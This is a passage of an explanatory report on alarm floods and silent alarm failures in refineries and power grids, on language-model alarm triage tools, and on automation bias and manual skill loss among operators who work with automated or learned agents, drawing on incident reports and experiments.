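A single cause can set off most of the alarms in a flood. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues simulated a refinery column that separates lighter from heavier hydrocarbons. Vapour from the top condenses and collects in a drum, and a pump returns some of the liquid to cool the column. If the pump weakens, the top of the column overheats and the first alarm sounds after 24 seconds. Less liquid leaves the drum, so it fills and sets off a second alarm at 80 seconds. The heat then spreads down the column, the liquid at the bottom runs low and the pressure rises. After 253 seconds, all eight of the column's alarms have sounded.

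Units like this share cooling water, steam and electricity. Losing cooling water sets off five alarms in the simulated column, so if 30 similar columns lost it together, one fault would produce 150 alarms.

Chattering alarms also contribute to floods. They switch on and off repeatedly, often because a noisy measurement is hovering around its limit. One that sounds every ten seconds produces 60 alarms in ten minutes, enough to count as a flood by itself.

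Other alarms are accurate but irrelevant in the plant's current state. When operators stop a pump on purpose, they intend the resulting low flow, but the alarm system may still report it. According to ABB, such alarms accumulate because adding one to a modern control system takes a mouse click. On the panels of the 1970s, each alarm took up space and engineering effort, so somebody had to justify it.

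### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the affected units during the morning but kept one running. In that unit, liquid hydrocarbons flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke a pipe there. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded about five hours after the disturbance began. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and repairs cost about £48 million.

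In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.3 seconds. Together they had 21.4 minutes of working time. The table compares that with the time they would have needed, depending on how much attention they gave each alarm.

| Time per alarm | What it allows | Time needed for 275 alarms | Multiple of the time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | A full response | 2,750 minutes | 129 |
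| 30 seconds (assumed) | Reading it and finding the right screen | 138 minutes | 6.4 |
| 5 seconds (assumed) | Reading it | 23 minutes | 1.1 |

The first row overstates the work, since many of the alarms must have shared a cause that one remedy would have fixed. But operators have to read alarms to find out which ones share a cause. Even at five seconds each, reading them would have taken these two operators slightly more time than they had, leaving none to control the plant.

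Better priorities would have helped. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends that about 5% of alarms have high priority. That would be about 14 of the 275 alarms, or seven for each operator, who could at least have read them in eleven minutes. Priorities would not have revealed the shut valve, though, because the alarm system depended on the same faulty indication as the operators. A display comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it could have shown that the indication was wrong.

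*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by the British safety regulator HSE, lists excessive alarms as one of several failures. Others were that the control screens gave no overview of the process and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The alarm flood left operators no chance of regaining control in the last eleven minutes, but they had already misunderstood the plant's condition for hours.

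### Ohio, 2003

The alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, failed in the opposite way. At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, its alarm software stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind that event, and the operators received no more alarms. At first the rest of the control system still collected valid data, so the operators could have checked their screens by hand if they had known the alarms had stopped.

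| Time | What happened | What reached the operators |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalled | No notice of the failure |
| 14:27 | A major line disconnected and reconnected | No alarm, but a call from a neighbouring utility at 14:32 |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main server failed, then its backup | Slow screens, and no word from the computer staff |
| 15:05 | A second major line disconnected | No alarm |
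| 15:08 | Computer staff restarted the main server | Still no alarms |
| 15:32 | A third major line disconnected | No alarm, but a call from the regional coordinator at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | The first line disconnected for good | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator told the computer staff that the alarms were not working | |

All three lines had touched overgrown trees while carrying less than their emergency limits. As each one shut off, more power flowed through the remaining lines. At about 16:06 the failures began to cascade, and some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity.

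There was plenty of evidence of trouble. When the neighbouring utility called about the first line, the operator dismissed the report because FirstEnergy's own system did not show a problem. The chart recorders kept scrolling but drew flat lines, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. The computer staff received automatic messages about the failed servers but did not tell the control room. After the restart, their diagnostics showed every process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem.

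NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American grid reliability body, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. This is a reasonable view of responsibility, since people had chosen to run an alarm system that gave no notice of its own failure. The technical fault is still no less important for designers, because operators took the absence of alarms as a sign of the grid's condition when, for nearly an hour and a half, it reflected only the state of a computer.

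### What silence means

Silence can mean that the plant is healthy or that the alarm system has failed, and how well an operator can tell the two apart depends on how often signals normally arrive. If they come at random at an average rate *r*, the probability that a working system produces none during a time *t* is

P(silence) = e^(−rt)

If a control room gets one alarm every ten minutes on average, the chance of no alarms in the 88 minutes between 14:14 and 15:42 is e^(−8.8), or about 1 in 6,600. The exact figure would differ because real alarms come in clusters. When alarms are normally regular, a long silence is itself a reason for suspicion, and a simple timer could detect it.

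A learned agent that sends one warning a month has a 99.8% chance of sending nothing in any given 88 minutes, even when it works properly. An operator can therefore learn almost nothing from its silence about whether it could still send a warning. This problem gets worse as agents become more reliable, because operators have fewer chances to see the warning system work.

A common safeguard is a heartbeat, a regular signal that a program is running. FirstEnergy's restarted server would probably have passed such a check, since its processes were running while the alarms stayed frozen. A stronger test is to feed a known abnormal case into the agent and check that a warning appears on the operator's screen. This can reveal a broken connection or a stalled program, but it can't show that the agent will recognise every real situation it can't handle.

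### Removing and hiding alarms

The basic remedy is rationalisation, in which a team of specialists and operators reviews each alarm, removes those that need no response, and records the cause, priority and correct action for the rest. ABB describes a gas plant in Egypt where this reduced alarms from 400 per ten minutes to 8, and unplanned shutdowns from 25 a year to 6. ABB sells the service, and other changes may have contributed to the drop in shutdowns. Eight alarms per ten minutes is still far above the target for steady operation.

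A full review takes a lot of work, so many plants start with the few alarms that sound most often. Chattering is usually easy to fix. Engineers can add a deadband, so that an alarm that sounds at 100 degrees clears only below 98, or they can require the measurement to stay over the limit for a few seconds before the alarm sounds. The delay leaves the operator less time to respond. Rationalisation does little to prevent chains of alarms like the one in the simulated column, where each of the eight alarms may be justified on its own.

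State-based suppression hides alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, such as low-flow alarms for a pump that is out of service, or a "high" alarm once the "very high" alarm for the same measurement has sounded. According to exida, a safety consultancy, the US Chemical Safety Board named the lack of state-based alarms as a contributing factor in a 2018 gas well blowout in Oklahoma that killed five workers.

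Alarm suppression works only if the system's data on the plant's state is correct. At Milford Haven, the system would have registered the outlet valve as open when it was shut, and a rule based on that valve's position could have hidden the alarms that contradicted the reading. Each rule also adds another reason an alarm might not sound, so operators need a way to see which alarms the system is suppressing.

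Grouping by cause goes further by presenting related alarms as a single event. Adhitya and colleagues describe methods that search past records for alarms that tend to occur together, and another that compares whole floods to find similar patterns. These methods can spare operators a lot of reading when a fault recurs, but a new fault, or two faults at once, may match nothing in the records.

Different faults can also produce identical alarms. In the simulated column, a loss of heating oil and a fouled heater set off the same three alarms in the same order. An operator can distinguish them by checking the oil flow, which has no alarm. A loss of cooling water and a fouled condenser also produce identical sequences, but the column has no measurement that would distinguish them. A grouping tool would be more useful in such a case if it listed both causes, since naming only one would be a guess.

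### Predicting alarms

Another approach is to tell operators about alarms before they sound. Adhitya and colleagues tested a tool called Early Warning on 61 chemical engineering students, who watched the simulated column and chose the cause of each fault from a list. Every student did two scored tasks with the tool and two without it, in random order. The tool announced alarms an average of 28 seconds in advance.

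| Measure | With Early Warning | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to diagnosis | 124 seconds | 144 seconds | 0.033 |
| Mean accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.174 |

A correct diagnosis scored 1, and a wrong one in the right part of the column scored 0.5. Students reached a diagnosis 20 seconds sooner with the tool, but they weren't more accurate. The researchers think the predictions gave students the same information as the alarms, only earlier, so they reasoned the same way and reached the same conclusions. More than three quarters of the students still rated the predictions as helpful.

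Among the weakest third of students, accuracy fell from 0.46 without the tool to 0.29 with it, while the strongest third scored 0.94 under both conditions. This may mean that early information encourages people who are unsure to answer too soon. However, the researchers sorted the students by their total score on these same tasks, which weakens the comparison. Students had to do well under both conditions to be in the top group, so its steady accuracy is partly a result of how it was defined.

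The tasks also never reached the threshold for a flood, since the longest had eight alarms. Even so, almost half of the students found the amount of information at least slightly overwhelming. In a real flood, a tool that announces each alarm in advance would double the number of alarm signals the operator receives.

### Language models for alarm triage

Since 2025, developers have been building tools that use language models to triage alarms, sorting them by urgency and likely cause. One is SEA-IT, from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR). It grew out of eGridGPT, a virtual assistant for grid operators. NLR's *eGridGPT* (2024) presents that work as the first research to apply large language models in a grid control room.

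SEA-IT gives alarms a priority, a location and a time for action. In an example from NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), an operator asks it to check the alarms and run simulations. It replies that lines at many substations are down and that no measurements are arriving, and it offers to restart the data link if the operator answers yes. This could be useful because one broken link can look like dozens of failed lines. But if the lines are down, the operator loses time by restarting the link.

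Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, says SEA-IT runs on the utility's own premises because security rules keep grid operators from using cloud services. Choi also lists obstacles to AI in control rooms, including confidential data that developers can't use for training and extreme events that a model wasn't trained on. The presentation reports no evaluation of SEA-IT.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, offers a similar tool called aLLarMa, which anyone can try for free. Operators can ask it questions about alarms in plain English and get summaries that show how the alarms relate to parts of the network. EPRI (2026) promises faster decisions and shorter response times, but its presentation of the tool's value includes no measurements to support this.

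Work in process plants is at an earlier stage. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) examines whether a language model that reasons at length can handle such disturbances. It cites an assessment that process control is the least mature use of language models in its field. The assessment also calls for designs in which something else validates a model's proposed action before anyone carries it out. Language models also aren't guaranteed to answer within a fixed time, which is a problem when the lead time is short.

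In 2025, Vyas and Mercangöz built a system in which one agent proposes actions, another checks them and a third asks again. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) describes their work and also cites a team that found large and small language models performed poorly on a benchmark. Newer models may do better, and monitoring machine health is a different task from sorting an alarm flood, but in both tasks a wrong answer could mislead an operator.

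Average accuracy would be a poor test of these tools. Suppose 199 of 200 alarms come from a dip in the power supply and one from an unrelated gas leak. A summary that attributes them all to the power dip would be right about 99.5% of the alarms but would miss the only one that needs an urgent response. A useful trial would put operators through simulated floods that include alarms from a second fault. It would also compare the language model with simply sorting alarms by priority, which significantly reduced failures in the formaldehyde plant.

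### When the agent adds a warning

When a learned agent warns its operator during an alarm flood, the operator has to divide their attention between the warning and the alarms. Warnings are likely to come during floods, because a large disturbance can both set off the flood and push the plant outside the conditions the agent was trained on. If several agents control different units, they may all send warnings at once.

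Suppose, with invented figures, that five alarms arrive each minute and an operator reads two a minute in the order they arrive. The agent sends its warning eight minutes into the flood, when 40 alarms have arrived and the operator has read 16. Reading the other 24 takes 12 minutes. The lead time in the earlier substation example was also 12 minutes, so the operator would see the warning just as the line disconnected.

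Real operators don't read alarms strictly in order, and a designer can give the warning its own sound and screen. But the substation remedy took the operator eight minutes in total, during which another 40 alarms would arrive. Some of them might need a faster response than the agent does.

An agent would compete less for the operator's attention if its warning replaced some alarms. For example, it could report that the cooling water has failed and group 30 related alarms under that message, which would leave the operator with less to read. The grouping may be wrong, so the full list has to stay easy to open. The agent should also hold back routine messages until the flood is over. In closed-loop control, a fallback controller that can keep the plant steady for a while helps more than any change to the message, because it gives the operator time to deal with the most urgent alarms before taking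 over.

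## Automation bias

An operator who has noticed the agent's warning still has to decide how far to rely on its advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking, and it can cause errors of commission or omission. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as adjusting a control valve that the agent has identified as faulty when the readings show that the supply behind it has failed. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. FirstEnergy's operators made omission errors in 2003, after their alarm software stalled.

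Commission errors mostly occur in decision support. In closed-loop control, the main danger is omission errors, because when an agent fails without a warning, the operator has to notice the failure unaided.

### Complacency and reasonable reliance

Complacency means checking automation less than the task requires. Researchers measure it by listing the readings someone would need to verify the aid's output and counting how many the person looks at. An operator can be complacent for years without consequences if the agent happens to be right, because commission and omission errors appear only when the agent is wrong.

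Automation bias can lead an operator to approve advice without checking it, even when they know the plant's state well. Being out of the loop is a different problem, in which the operator has lost track of the plant's state and may misjudge the advice even after checking it carefully.

Automation bias is hard to separate from reasonable reliance. If an aid is right 98 times out of 100, an operator who always follows it will sometimes make a commission error, but may still be using their time well. Whether an error reflects bias depends on how much time and effort a check would have taken and how likely it was to find a problem, which can't be judged from the error alone.

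### When a check is worth the time

A check is worth making if

p × d × L > t × k

Here *p* is the probability that the advice is wrong, *d* is the probability that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from acting on wrong advice, *t* is the check's length in minutes, and *k* is the cost per minute of delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrong advice costs €500,000 and a two-minute check catches 80% of errors.

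| Situation | Chance that the advice is wrong | Expected saving from a check | Cost of a minute's delay | Cost of the check | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet evening | 2% | €8,000 | €100 | €200 | Yes |
| Disturbance the agent knows from training | 2% | €8,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 | No |
| Disturbance unlike its training | 10% | €40,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 | Yes |

In the second situation, the operator is right to accept the advice unchecked, although this will go wrong one time in 50. In the third, the time pressure is the same, but checking is worth the time it takes. The operator may not be able to tell these two disturbances apart.

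A hard deadline changes the calculation again. In the earlier substation example, the operator had three minutes to spare, so a two-minute check would do almost no harm. A four-minute check would guard against a 2% chance of bad advice, but the relay would certainly disconnect the line before the check was finished. The longer check would make sense only if following bad advice were more than 62.5 times as harmful as losing the line. Under pressure, the useful checks are therefore short and prepared in advance, such as looking at the heating oil flow in the refinery column described earlier.

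### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated plant

The most detailed evidence on how people handle wrong advice in process control comes from a series of experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology. The researchers used a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which they designed to make demands similar to those of a control room. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range until a valve leaks or a sensor fails. A master alarm then comes on, and an automated aid names the fault. The participant has to send the right repair order and control the affected part by hand during the 60 seconds the repair takes. Participants also have two side tasks to attend to. Each reading appears only when the participant clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers could log exactly what people checked.

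Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report two of these experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In the first, 14 of the 56 engineering students worked without an aid, and the other 42 each used one of three versions. One only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student approved. The researchers warned all 42 that the aid could be wrong and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the nineteenth wrong.

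Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without one, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The three versions of the aid did not differ significantly, so leaving the choice of remedy to the student gave no clear protection against a wrong diagnosis.

Even so, the aid made people more accurate overall. Across all 19 faults, students with an aid sent the right repair order first about 98% of the time, against about 91% for those without one. The aid was a success for ordinary faults, but whether it was worth having depends on how much damage the one wrong diagnosis would do, which the average doesn't reflect.

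More surprisingly, 11 of the 18 students who followed the aid had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults. Those who missed it kept to their usual pace and seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. In the calculation above, this lowers *d* but not *t*, because the check takes as long as before but finds fewer errors.

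The second experiment stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, then asked what they had seen. Eleven of 88 students had accepted it. Six of them hadn't checked everything. The other five had, but four couldn't correctly recall the readings, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Logs of which screens an operator opened before approving an action are therefore weak evidence that the operator checked it.

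Two earlier experiments from the same laboratory, both from 2008, used the same kind of task. In one, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper tested 24 participants. In the other, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey also tested 24 participants but excluded one.

| Experiment | People with an aid | Share who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008 | 24 | 21% |
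| Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008 | 23 | 74% |
| First experiment of 2012 | 42 | 43% |
| Second experiment of 2012, no earlier failure | 44 | 20% |
| Second experiment of 2012, one earlier failure | 44 | 5% |

Rates ranged from 5% to 74% among similar people doing similar tasks, so none of these figures can serve as a forecast for a control room. Across the studies, though, some trained people accepted a diagnosis they could have rejected, even though they had been warned in advance and could check the right readings with a click.

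### Why experience doesn't remove the problem

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. They also found that automation bias can affect teams, so a second person in the control room is not a reliable safeguard.

They explain both problems mainly by attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring the automation. People then tend to attend to whatever seems most useful, and an aid that is nearly always right gives them little reason to look at the raw readings. Every check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less necessary. Expertise helps an operator interpret a reading only if they attend to it, and an expert who has worked with a reliable agent for years has made many more checks that found nothing.

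Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots in a simulator had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. The pilots made more correct decisions when an automated aid gave them correct advice than when they had no advice. They did worse than with no advice when the aid was wrong, mainly because they followed it even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified the type of icing.

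More recent work suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias when the task is realistic. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast, or gave professionals a task unlike their own. All four studies that found no bias gave domain experts a realistic task, and the studies that did the same but found bias reported much weaker effects. By this account, much of the bias in the literature comes from people who had no reason to check the automation. Control room operators know the plant and answer for what happens to it, so they have a reason to check.

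Medicine falls somewhere in between. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines automation bias among pathologists, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. If clinicians made 20 errors in 100 cases unaided, they would make about 25 with wrong advice. In the first Berlin experiment of 2012, the error rate on the misdiagnosed fault was six times as high with an aid as without one, but that ratio is very rough because only one unaided student got it wrong.

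It isn't clear whether time pressure makes the bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the findings as mixed and suggests the effect may depend on the task. Difficulty and habit do seem to matter. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that over-reliance on recommendations grew as people kept using the system. It also argues that people who are very unsure of a decision have little choice but to follow the system's advice, because the advice does little to improve their understanding. Pilots in one of its studies said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected having to review every recommendation. Given the calculation above, their position is sensible as long as they can tell which recommendations to review.

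Evidence from control rooms is thin. The formaldehyde plant experiment, for instance, measured how quickly and how well people responded with an adviser, not how often they accepted wrong advice. Real operators know more than students and have more at stake, which should make them better at catching errors. But the students met a wrong diagnosis after at most 20 correct ones, in an afternoon or less, whereas an operator may see thousands of correct recommendations over several years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory has to compress these effects into a few hours. Operators probably miss wrong advice in the same ways as people in the experiments, but nobody yet knows whether they do so more or less often.

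### Explanations

The EU's AI Act calls for people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone does little to prevent it. Many of the Berlin students followed the aid despite explicit warnings. Designers have therefore looked for ways to change the advice itself.

One proposed remedy is to add an explanation to the AI's output. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested analyses written by a language model to help people judge an AI's predictions about income and reoffending. The analyses made no significant difference to accuracy or to over-reliance, which the study measured as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted. Neither task resembles running a plant, but explanations take time to read, and that is hard to justify when operators have little time to act and no benefit has been measured.

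Showing how confident the AI is may reduce automation bias. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displayed confidence levels helped people rely on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A number or colour is also quick to read. But the display helps only if the agent's confidence is accurate, and an agent can be confidently wrong in a situation unlike its training.

### Evidence for and against several options

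TenneT's GridOptions shows operators evidence for and against each strategy, whereas a conventional advisory system would give them one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call this approach evaluative AI and write that it draws on the operator's expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, since operators choosing between strategies must at least compare them.

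TenneT's evidence so far concerns users' experience of the tool. *User experience evaluation of an AI-based decision-support tool* measured acceptance, trust, performance, usability and workload among all of the tool's end users, and the tool scored highly on almost every measure. But high trust is desirable only if the tool is reliable, and researchers would have to show operators some bad strategies to find out whether they would reject them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) ran a similar test in emergency medicine, giving 35 clinicians time-critical cases and simulated AI support that was right only 75% of the time. TenneT could build the same kind of test from old forecasts.

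Results from other tasks suggest caution. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing both answers raised their accuracy when the model was right, but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people worked on parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers. The strategies in GridOptions are not independent opinions either, because they all depend on the same forecast. If that forecast is badly wrong, the evidence for and against every one of them may be wrong as well.

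Comparing strategies also takes time. Operators have that time in the evening, when they plan for the next day. For an unplanned outage, Koster and colleagues propose that the operator narrow the search to one region and that the optimiser run for less than five minutes, with the aim of producing a single plan. The operator would still see the trade-offs, but comparing alternatives would offer the least protection when time is shortest.

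Rejecting the advice also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing an AI's suggested annotations were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If an operator can approve a plan with one click but has to build the alternative from scratch, the interface favours approval. A ready-made second plan or a safe holding action would make the first plan easier to reject.

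### Judgement before advice

Another approach is to ask operators for their own diagnosis before showing them the agent's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a type of design that *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes as prompting people to engage more reflectively with a recommendation. Amazu and colleagues' advice to delay suggestions in the formaldehyde plant is based on the same idea.

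Operators who make their own judgement before seeing an AI's answer may still defer to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants identified an object before they saw the AI's answer, and some then switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. Judging first does at least let the operator see that there is a disagreement to resolve.

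Asking the operator for a judgement before showing the advice takes the most time. In the substation example, the operator needs six minutes to notice, orient and decide, and would see the advice only after that. This would leave only the three spare minutes to read the advice and settle any disagreement. The approach therefore suits day-ahead planning and training much better than an emergency.

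A shorter version is a fixed pause before the agent acts. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) tested an aid that carried out its plan unless the operator vetoed it within a set time. According to Manzey and colleagues, people with this aid spent more time checking its diagnoses than people who had to carry out the actions themselves. When Manzey's team replaced the veto with an approval button, this difference disappeared. Students with the most automated aid sent the correct repair order after an average of 21 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for the others, partly because they checked less. With a fixed pause, operators gain nothing by approving quickly. But practice effects and differences in time pressure make the 2002 result harder to interpret, and an aid that acts by default is dangerous if the operator is busy elsewhere.

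### Deliberate failures in training

The best-supported countermeasure is to let people see the aid fail. In the second experiment of 2012, half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid failed again at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Between the two failures, the students who had seen the aid fail also checked more of the necessary readings (97% against 92%) without taking significantly longer. Their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. Only 11 students in total followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

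Seeing an aid fail seems to make people more alert only to the kind of failure they have seen. Bahner and colleagues gave half of their participants a training session in which the aid missed two of ten faults. When the aid missed a fault in the test, 18% of this group failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of those who had only been told that failures might occur. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis later in the same test, the two groups followed it about equally often, at an overall rate of 74%.

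These results seem to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias, but the two are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people in every group still made errors. Practice with an aid that always works is also very different from practice with one that fails.

The great advantage of this countermeasure for handovers under pressure is that most of the work is done before the emergency. It takes simulator time, but it adds nothing to the screen and, in the 2012 experiment, did not significantly lengthen the check. Trainers would have to include both missed faults and wrong advice. With a learned agent, they also have to find realistic failures to show, and the failure that matters may be one that nobody has seen yet. How long the benefit lasts is also unknown. The students kept checking for two hours, but an operator might have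 to keep checking for a year before the agent is wrong.

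## Loss of manual skill

An operator who rightly rejects the agent's advice, or takes over after the agent fails, has to run the plant without it. Skill atrophy, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, can make this harder by weakening hand control, diagnosis or plant knowledge. Hand control is knowing which valve or switch to move, how far, in what order and when. An operator with weak hand control acts slowly or makes slips. Diagnosis is working out from the readings what has gone wrong. Weak diagnosis makes orienting take longer and can lead to the wrong remedy. Plant knowledge is familiarity with one installation, such as knowing which valve sticks or which line overloads first on a windy night. Without it, an operator may choose a remedy that works on most installations but not on this one.

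Experienced operators can forget manual skills, but people hired after the agent arrived may never learn them. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) draws on a theory in which a learned skill stays in long-term memory and people lose only their access to it. If that is right, a little practice can bring back a forgotten skill, but it can't do much for somebody who never had it.

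### Forgetting how to start a plant

Frank and Kluge ran three experiments at Ruhr University Bochum, with 80 engineering students in each. In a two-hour session, the students learned to start up a simulated wastewater plant. The procedure had 13 steps, such as setting a valve to a certain flow and waiting for a tank to fill, and students had three or four minutes to complete it. In one experiment, the order of the steps was fixed. In another, the last steps depended on which of two temperatures crossed a limit. In the remaining one, students had to run a second sequence in parallel.

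Two weeks later, the participants started the plant again without the manual. In between, one group in each experiment had practised four start-ups in about half an hour, using the manual. The table shows the average output of purified gas, in litres, at the end of training and two weeks later.

| Start-up task | No refresher | Practice refresher after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 337, then 83 | 329, then 207 |
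| Order depends on a temperature | 396, then 19 | 378, then 106 |
| Two sequences in parallel | 490, then 44 | 435, then 294 |

Without a refresher, output fell by 75 to 95%. These figures exaggerate the forgetting, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best training run with the first run two weeks later. The plant also produces gas only after the final step, so a student who remembered most of the procedure could still produce nothing. Counting mistakes is a less severe measure. Students without a refresher initially made 11 to 27% of the possible mistakes and later made 53 to 67%. Students given practice made 26 to 35%.

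Other groups had a different refresher, either a test in which they started up the plant once without the manual or computer exercises about the procedure. Across the three experiments, practice led to significantly fewer mistakes than the test. Frank and Kluge still suggest that the test may be the most worthwhile option because it takes less time. Yet they report about 30 minutes for each, and students practised in groups of four but took the test one at a time, so practice seems more efficient. When the order of steps varied, the computer exercises did not work as well as running the plant. Students who had done only those exercises produced less than one litre on average.

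*Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019) repeated the fixed-order task with 76 students and added stress. Just before the retest, half the students did a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of two cold, unresponsive assessors. Their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose sharply, but their output didn't suffer. Among the unstressed students, output fell from 360 litres to 127 without a refresher and to 257 with one. The starting figure was from the last training run, not the best one as in the earlier comparison, so the choice of baseline doesn't fully explain the large drop.

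Stress did affect a side task, reporting the level of one tank every 50 seconds. Students who had practised made all three reports when calm but averaged 2.4 under stress. The equivalent in a control room would be an operator who restarts one unit correctly but misses what is happening in the next.

By the third attempt, the groups performed equally well again. This supports the idea that the skill was still there but hard to recall. However, a disturbance may not allow three attempts. In the earlier substation example, switching took two minutes and the operator had three to spare. Two failed attempts would take four minutes, even if they did not harm the grid.

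The refresher made no significant difference to scores on a written test about the procedure. This may be because everyone took the test after five start-ups, which would have reminded them of it. Still, a company that checks its operators with a written exam could easily miss a loss of manual skill.

All these students were novices, and the gap was only two weeks. Experienced operators should forget more slowly, but they may go for months or years without using a skill. According to a summary of research on skill decay by Ruhr University Bochum (2022), how long people retain a skill depends on how complex the process is, how they learned it, and their ability, motivation and experience. *What should I do now?* reports two small field studies of short refreshers in chemical companies. In one, 24 trainee technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality, and afterwards made fewer errors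 and responded faster.

### Airline pilots

Research on pilots covers a much longer period of automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away their automatic systems. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

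The 16 pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills. Only two ever practised with all the automatic flight controls off, but when all 16 had to fly that way on arrival, they left their course once in 48 assignments. They missed 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2% on autopilot, but the difference wasn't significant. Their speed control did get worse during an aborted landing, the busiest phase.

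Navigation without the computer went much worse, and only one pilot got through it without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the old radio equipment, but they failed to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

The pilots' ability to diagnose failures also suffered. The researchers secretly disabled the system that reports instrument failures and then made instruments fail. When one altimeter failed, every pilot remarked on it, but five never checked the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots eventually diagnosed the problem, but 15 also slowed down until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such failures did no better than the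 rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airline training repeats a few familiar failures. That would fit the finding that people who have seen an aid fail become alert only to that type of failure.

The study found that the pilots' thinking skills were weak. Decay is the most likely reason, since all 16 had trained thoroughly in the old navigation method, but the study did not measure their skills earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Following the automation closely may preserve the skill, or some pilots may just concentrate better than others.

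The pilots' retained skill at flying by hand is little reassurance for control rooms. Flying by hand is a continuous physical skill, whereas most manual control in a plant consists of remembering steps, timing them and keeping track of what has been done. Casner and colleagues count those abilities among the thinking skills, and the Bochum students lost them within two weeks.

### Doctors after the arrival of AI

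Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who, unlike the students and pilots, had worked with a learned system. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marked suspected growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The tool was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

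Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% of 648 examinations. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

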